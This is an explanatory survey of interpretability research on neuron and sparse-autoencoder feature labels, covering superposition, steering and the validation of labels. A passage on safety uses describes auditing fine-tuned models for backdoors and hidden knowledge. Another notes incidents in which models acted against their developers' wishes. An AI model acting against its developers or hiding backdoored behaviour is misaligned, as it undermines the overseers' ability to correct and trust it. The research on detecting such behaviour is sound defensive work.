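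On most tasks, patching the neurons that GPT-4 had linked to a concept had about as much effect as patching neurons chosen at random. Neurons linked to numbers had more effect than random ones, but even these had far less than neurons the researchers picked by directly measuring which ones responded to the relevant words. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons picked this way accounted for 80% of the effect. GPT-4's descriptions would therefore have been little help to someone trying to edit the information about capital cities in GPT-2.

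OpenAI had said that its descriptions covered only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next, so the patching results don't refute them. But the results do show that it would be a mistake to read the descriptions as an account of how GPT-2 works. Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This evidence is limited, because if several neurons carry the same information, patching one may change nothing even though the network uses it.

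Many of the descriptions were also vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". It is hard to test whether a neuron responds to "pizza and related food items" when it is unclear whether that includes pasta.

### Catching labels that are too broad

Bills and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-4's descriptions were too broad, which is hard to detect from top-activating examples alone. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. In a set of six pictures, it is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" fits the three active pictures as well as "pet" does, and only the other three pictures show that it is wrong.

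Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on the measures researchers use to score labels, inspired by the 2018 randomisation tests for saliency maps. They started with a correct label and either removed half of the cases it covered or added cases that did not belong. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Judging only the top activations failed, as did correlation calculated from a mixture of top and random examples, which Bills and colleagues had used.

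A better test needs examples from the whole range of activations, but having people judge them used to be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large study of image neurons from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative pictures and combining people's ratings more efficiently.

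## The cat-and-car neuron and the 2026 return to single neurons

A list of top-activating examples can lead to opposite mistakes about a neuron. If the strongest examples all show cats, a researcher may call it a cat neuron and never find out that it also responds to cars. If they show cats and cars, the researcher may dismiss it as an arbitrary mixture that nobody can interpret. Both conclusions consider only what activates the neuron, and leave out how training led it to respond to those things and what the rest of the network does with its activation.

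From about 2020, many interpretability researchers came to believe that most neurons in large networks mixed unrelated concepts, and began studying SAE features instead. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### The neuron and the car circuit

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle property, they used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image to activate the neuron more strongly. The images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that the neuron responded to separate things.

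Neurons like this make a network hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can examine separately.

Olah and colleagues thought a circuit in the same network showed why such neurons form. A neuron in a middle layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its connections to the next layer were spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, and that layer had no matching car neuron. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing didn't look like a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called it superposition and suggested that it saved neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together, later layers could still distinguish them.

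### Fitting three concepts into two neurons

A small made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to store three concepts. Each concept gets its own pair of activations:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), dog = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a neuron in the next layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If the image contains only a cat, the check for cats gives 1. The checks for cars and dogs both give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network correctly detects only the cat.

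If the image contains a car and a dog, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the checks for cars and dogs each give 0.5 instead of 1. The concepts interfere with each other, so the method works well only when few of them occur together. Larger layers have room for more concepts. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

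*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* was written after its author twice met people who had confused the two ideas. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, is one possible explanation. Suppose two neurons store only two concepts, with cat = (1, 1) and car = (1, −1). Each neuron's activation changes for both concepts, but the two directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. Finding a neuron that responds to both cats and cars therefore isn't enough to show superposition.

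Popular accounts often went straight from the cat-and-car neuron to superposition as its explanation. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced the neuron as the kind of puzzle that superposition solved. In the research literature, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original attempt to trace circuits neuron by neuron, and reports that SAEs could split some of them into purer parts.

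### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the two had misread it. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out, and according to Cammarata, none does. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no second published case.

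Olah and colleagues had applied a similar check to other neurons in 2020. They argued that curve detectors really detect curves, partly because later neurons for circles and spirals use them as expected. The idea of superposition became influential without similar evidence that later neurons used the stored car.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the retrained version. The training data and the number of neurons stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the difference.

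Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, because the smallest versions should then have had the most arbitrary neurons. It is better evidence than the car circuit because the experiment varied the supposed cause and observed the effect. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret, and the essay is presented as informal and a working hypothesis.

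The essay makes a similar case for language models, but counts poles rather than neurons. In many current language models, including the Qwen and Llama families, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g, called the gate, and u are both weighted sums of the numbers entering the layer. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that gives almost zero when g is far below zero. Since u can be negative, the activation can be too. A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles, and they can serve different functions.

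In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and they did not yet understand 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters (trained values).

In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The change from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a single scale, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the later figure, because a neuron with a different role at each pole counts as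 two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron.

### Weak activations and growing neurons

The 90% also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time. A researcher who counts only strong activations would find one job, while one who includes weak activations might find several related jobs. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

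The tool can also credit a neuron with jobs it doesn't have. The Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool considered only the preceding text and missed this, so the neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron grows offshoots, as a tree branch does. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", but "diy" connects the two.

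A clever person can connect almost any two things through a chain of associations, so such a chain is weak evidence. The order of events in training is stronger evidence. If "diy" appears after "iy" and before "do it yourself", the chain describes what happened in training. Cammarata reports seeing this growth everywhere it was possible to look, including in the least legible neurons of a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

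People also find patterns easily. In the BERT study that included neuron 221, annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of random directions. We would need to know how random directions score by the same standard before treating 90% as a fact about neurons in particular.

### Testing neurons by removing and predicting activations

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced some of these judgements with measurements. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them.

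Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The result supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations, since the weak ones contributed little on average. But the effect could be larger on rare inputs, so someone looking for a rare dangerous behaviour would need to test those inputs separately.

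The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which parts of the network caused them and how later parts used them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues then tested. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a simulation test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and substituted ones predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions also helped a model write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

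Writing new text from a description is a demanding test, because a description that merely fitted the old examples would probably fail. But it can miss errors. In the "2000 and 2001" example from Huang and colleagues, text written from the faulty description would still include "2000" and activate the neuron, and random text would rarely reveal the mistake. Near misses, such as sentences that mention only 2001, would reveal it.

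### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model and excludes part of that model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues did not alter the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

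inneratom-ai then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense, meaning that they have no separate experts. In each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
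|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each neuron had one clear job, a large model could use 286,000 of them on a token, which may be far too many for a person to read. We therefore can't conclude from these numbers that the neurons are mixtures.

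Routing could also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to an expert, that expert's neurons will respond mostly to legal text, even if they would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The critics have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token. They have invited Goodfire to respond and plan a separate study of the 90% figure.

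### The neuron that adds "John"

A neuron can respond to unrelated things but have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output.

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. A single MLP neuron adds

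a × w

where a is its activation and w is a fixed list of numbers, or vector. The activation changes from one text to another, but w never does. The neuron can add more or less of w, or its opposite, −w.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Looking at what the neuron adds reveals the connection, since both answers need the same name. Someone who looked only at the prompts might miss this and call the neuron a meaningless mixture of hacking and scripture.

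An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. The neuron adds John through its negative pole (−w), so a researcher who collected only its highest positive activations would be looking at the wrong pole.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate numbers into concepts, to read what a neuron adds. The J-lens takes Jacobians, which are tables of how much each number in a later result would change if an earlier number changed slightly, and averages them over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add noise to this average, and that an improved version of the J-lens is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

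Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This concerns what neurons add, so it doesn't contradict earlier findings that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The John neuron fits both findings. Writers should therefore specify whether they are describing a neuron's triggers or its effects.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If the meaning changed at every layer, a researcher would need a new translation for each one.

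### Circuits of about two hundred neurons

Neurons may also have looked worse than SAE features because researchers compared the wrong numbers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier studies used the MLP's output, where each position is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Elhage and colleagues' argument about rotating axes applies to that output, so there is no strong reason to expect its positions to line up with concepts. When Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

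They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested the choice on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit C, they kept its neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They then calculated

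faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, averaged over the sentences. M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, which should bring the same ratio down to 0.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, so neuron circuits were as small as circuits of SAE features. Part of the improvement came from a better attribution method. Neurons did somewhat worse than SAE features with Integrated Gradients, but just as well with RelP, which replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations when it calculates the scores. The final tests used the original model, so the approximations could affect which neurons the researchers chose but not how well those neurons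 performed.

The 200 neurons in this circuit and the 286,000 that Gemma 3 needed come from different tests. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make the difference between two verb forms when all the others stay at their averages. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before when all the others are set to zero. Quoting either number as "how many neurons the model uses" leaves out the task and what was done to the other neurons.

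Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and the sentences follow templates. Arora and colleagues also tested slightly harder questions that require two steps, such as finding a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, including the step from city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

### Where superposition may remain

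Even if neurons are mostly clear, superposition could exist elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Compressing information is much more necessary in the residual stream because every layer shares it. Using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

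This view could reconcile the BERT results with the newer ones, because BERT's final embedding is more like the residual stream than the inside of an MLP.

Older image networks still provide evidence against relying on neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations captured less of what the network did and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata's results suggest that AlexNet's old design could be part of the reason, but a claim about neurons in Qwen still may not hold for AlexNet.

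### Finding harmful text and hidden behaviour

Neurons would be convenient for safety work because they are already part of the model. A trained classifier needs labelled examples, and an SAE needs its own training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could do the same jobs without labelled examples or extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and what the J-lens showed they added.

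The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with good labels should therefore still train a classifier, while neurons could help when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples. Adding a neuron's vector w steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

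The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Some of the test models had backdoors, so a particular trigger made them behave differently. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This requires a copy of that model, which a company that did the fine-tuning would have but an outside auditor might not.

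They used the same approach on models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Testing a model only by asking it questions could miss this, because the model may fail to answer whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

### From named neurons to explained behaviour

A monitor built from neurons has to work on text that wasn't used to name those neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks Goodfire which texts its results came from and suggests harder ones, including nonsense, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, developers' standing instructions to a model, and invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The lesson of neuron 221 also applies to the 10 billion tokens used by Tigges and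 colleagues, because the size of a sample doesn't ensure that it includes the unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

testingthewaters also proposes a simple test of usefulness: whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. If a neuron for Colorado is active in a passage about Colorado, the label may be correct and still add nothing. The John neuron does better, because it connects two prompts that seem unrelated.

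Complex behaviour is harder still. Even for a single fact, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got it wrong. The neurons generally represented related concepts, so the researchers could interpret each one, but they would still need to know how the neurons combined to predict which change would alter the answer. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a similar limit in experiments on the small model Gemma-2-2B. Changing one token could control whether the model engaged with a request, but the paper calls this "not a full explanation of unsafe intent".

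Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models entirely through their parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal. The team also investigates incidents in which models have acted against their developers' wishes. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Accurate names for the model's neurons could provide clues, but an investigator would still have to test which neurons affected the decision.

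## A sparse-autoencoder feature whose label did not predict its effect

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the text that activates it, but people often read the name as a description of how the feature affects the model's output. A feature's effect can differ from what its activating text suggests, as it did for the neuron that adds "John". For example, a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" may be active when a chatbot explains that it has no feelings, but we can't infer from this what the chatbot will write if someone increases the feature's activation.

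The difference matters when people use features to control a model. For example, a developer who suppresses a feature labelled "deception" needs to know whether this makes the model more honest and what else it changes.

### How a feature gets its label

Let x be the list of a network's activations at one position in a text. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list z, which has one activation for each feature and is mostly zeros:

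z = ReLU(Wx + b)

The decoder then rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction d by its activation and adding up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b′

Training adjusts W, b, b′ and the directions to reduce this loss, averaged over many texts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds x. The second penalises it for using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

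In the example with two neurons and three concepts, an image of a car and a dog gave the activations (−1, 0). An SAE that had learned the three directions could reconstruct these activations exactly by setting "car" and "dog" to 1 and "cat" to 0.

The encoder determines which text activates a feature, while the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the network. Labels are usually based only on the text that activates the feature. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) labelled features much as Bills and colleagues had labelled GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 top-activating passages. Each label was then scored by how often a second copy of the model, given the description, correctly judged whether a passage activated the feature. Guessing would score 50%.

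Researchers often confirm a label by steering the model with the feature's direction at some strength and checking whether the output fits the label. This check is sensible but covers only one feature at one strength.

### One feature with two voices

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the steering strength, steered several features at once, and compared the results with steering along random directions. They mostly used Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and repeated parts of the work on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

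Researchers labelled one Qwen feature "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model wrote sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each at five steering strengths. A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
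|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken text | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Subtracting the feature made disclaimers rarer, but so did adding it, which should not happen if the feature simply produced disclaimers. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

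The zeros in the table's second row make the text at +500 look better than it was. The standard check for broken text catches very short answers and repeated words or characters, but not recycled phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also counted answers that repeated no five-word sequence and used a reasonably varied vocabulary. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The change of voice is real, but on Qwen it mostly came with damaged text and did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

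Gemma's text was much cleaner. A feature with a similar label was steered at −200 while the model answered open-ended questions, such as what fascinated it. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Of the steered answers, 88.9% passed the stricter check. The label would predict fewer disclaimers when the feature is subtracted, but it would not predict the "we" voice. The Gemma result therefore shows only that the label was incomplete, not that it was wrong.

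The steering may also have been too strong to reveal the feature's normal role. Qwen's activations have an average length of about 840 while it writes an answer, so adding 500 at every position is a large push. The label may well be accurate for ordinary text, but people who steer models often use strong pushes, and they choose features by their labels.

We don't know how often labels are misleading in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other clear case, but they could easily have missed some because the strengths that changed Qwen's style also damaged its text. They also took their labels from their own collection of answers, and might have found the second voice by searching more varied text. For Qwen and Gemma, they used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the base models, before chat training.

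### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", while the model answered six prompts. Three of the prompts were everyday requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing any one feature at −500 left the answers to these requests intact. When they suppressed all three features at −500, some recipes kept their headings and layout but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content.

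Suppressing three features together changes the activations more than suppressing just one of them, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the combination matters. The researchers therefore suppressed the philosophy feature alone at −1000, and also tried 50 random directions at that strength. Both interventions changed the length and direction of the activations about as much as suppressing the three features together did. As a further control, the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features with labels unrelated to philosophy.

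| Change to the model | Answers containing placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) |

The size of the push can't explain the difference between the three features and the random directions. But the standard check flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of answers as broken when other sets of three features were suppressed, compared with 4.2% for the original three. Suppressing several features this strongly seems to damage the text whichever features are chosen, and the original three are unusual in the kind of damage they cause.

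On Llama, pushing along the three features together was not clearly worse than an equally large push along one feature. The check flagged 20.8% of everyday answers with three features and 12.5% with one, a difference that could be due to chance with 24 answers each. It flagged none of the 120 answers with random directions. This is good evidence that feature directions do more harm than random ones, but weaker evidence that a group of features has a joint role that no single feature has.

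Even if each feature passes a test separately, a developer can't infer that suppressing them together is safe. Someone who plans to suppress several features should test them together, at the intended strength, and on tasks unrelated to the labels.

### Good label scores from random networks

A label can also accurately describe what activates a feature without showing that the model learned anything. To test for this, researchers use a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed finding should not appear. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the 2018 saliency tests to SAEs. They took the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on both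 the original and randomized models.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a control that gave the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each token, the scores fell nearly to chance.

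One possible explanation is that a random network still receives a different list of numbers for each token, and its layers may preserve much of that difference. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on one particular word, and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues showed in small artificial examples that random layers can preserve this kind of structure, but they didn't establish that this happens in Pythia.

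Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores did not reflect. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Their result shows that a high average label score is not enough to demonstrate that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

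### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed every decoder direction at random and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

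The main comparisons used Gemma-2-2B. Label accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature was 0.69 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

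The random parts were less successful than these figures suggest. The closest matches to full training generally came from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a good deal. Its cosine-similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was originally at right angles to it. The stricter versions did worse on several tests. The editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 with fixed random decoder directions, and only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7 with a fixed random encoder.

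The result still counts against treating a good label as evidence about a feature's effect. The label test measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. An SAE can do well on it even if its decoder directions, which determine what its features add to the network, have stayed close to their initial values.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to test whether SAEs could find them. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common. Accurate reconstruction of activations is therefore poor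 evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, although SAEs do not always miss them. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

### No single correct dictionary

A feature's label also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features. Such a set would be unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no feature could be broken down further.

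Completeness was tested by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Accuracy in rebuilding the activations improved when an added feature supplied something the smaller SAE lacked, and fell when the feature only repeated what was already there. In an SAE with 1,536 features trained on GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features, including one for the phrase "make sure".

The features of larger SAEs were often combinations of other features, so a bigger dictionary is not always better. The loss encourages these combinations. In the example of the car and the dog, using the two separate features adds 2λ to the loss. An SAE with room for one more direction could learn (−1, 0) as a single "car and dog" feature, which would rebuild the image just as well and add only λ. This lowers the loss a little on every image that contains both, even though the new feature adds no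 information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns leave a lot out.

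They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, although their methods can't identify that size in advance. They studied only two small language models and are unsure whether a canonical set exists at all. An auditor who finds no "deception" feature in one dictionary should therefore try others before concluding that the model lacks that concept.

### Describing features by their outputs

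If labels based on inputs predict outputs poorly, one remedy is to base the labels on outputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this that take little computation. One multiplies a feature's direction by the table of weights that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most. The other amplifies the feature on a few prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

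One sparse-autoencoder feature was active on text about business competition but promoted words about war. Either description would be misleading alone, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test the descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered a model with the described feature and with two other random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of SAE features from Gemma-2, descriptions from top-activating examples led to the right choice 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two output-based methods. Descriptions from top-activating examples were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining the methods generally worked best on both tests. The steering test is noisy, and output-based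 methods work poorly for features that don't correspond to words, such as one that tracks position in a sentence.

In a manual comparison of 100 features, the input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output-based description was more general or covered a different aspect of the same feature. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so these figures may understate how often the two kinds of description disagree.

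Output descriptions can also help when a dataset is too narrow. In some of the Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features seemed "dead" because nothing in the dataset activated them. Prompts based on output descriptions activated 62% of the dead features sampled from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those sampled from MLPs. As with neuron 221 in BERT, what a feature seems to do can depend on which texts someone searched.

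### Features that direct attention

Some features may have no useful description in words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights alone to calculate which tokens activate each feature, which tokens it promotes, and how it affects attention in the next layer. Attention determines which earlier positions the network draws information from.

In two sizes of Gemma-2, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on the cut-offs Liu and Deng chose, and a feature could represent an abstract idea without favouring particular tokens. Their evidence about attention is stronger because they tested it by ablation. When they removed features they had identified from the weights as directing what a position attends to, attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparable features.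 A label based on top-activating text would probably omit this role.

### Testing whether a feature is needed

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. These features should be the easiest to label correctly. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word, so the labels usually did predict something about the effect.

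The effect of the deletion depended on the SAE family, a set of SAEs that share a training method. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to near its previous rank among possible next words 96–98% of the time. Features from two other families were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues report such differences even between SAEs trained on the same model. Anyone who claims that a model "needs" a feature should therefore name the SAE that the feature came from.

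A feature can also match a concept's direction without responding to the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy network with known concepts and counted a concept as found if some SAE direction matched it closely. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matching features never fired when their concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a deliberately poor one.

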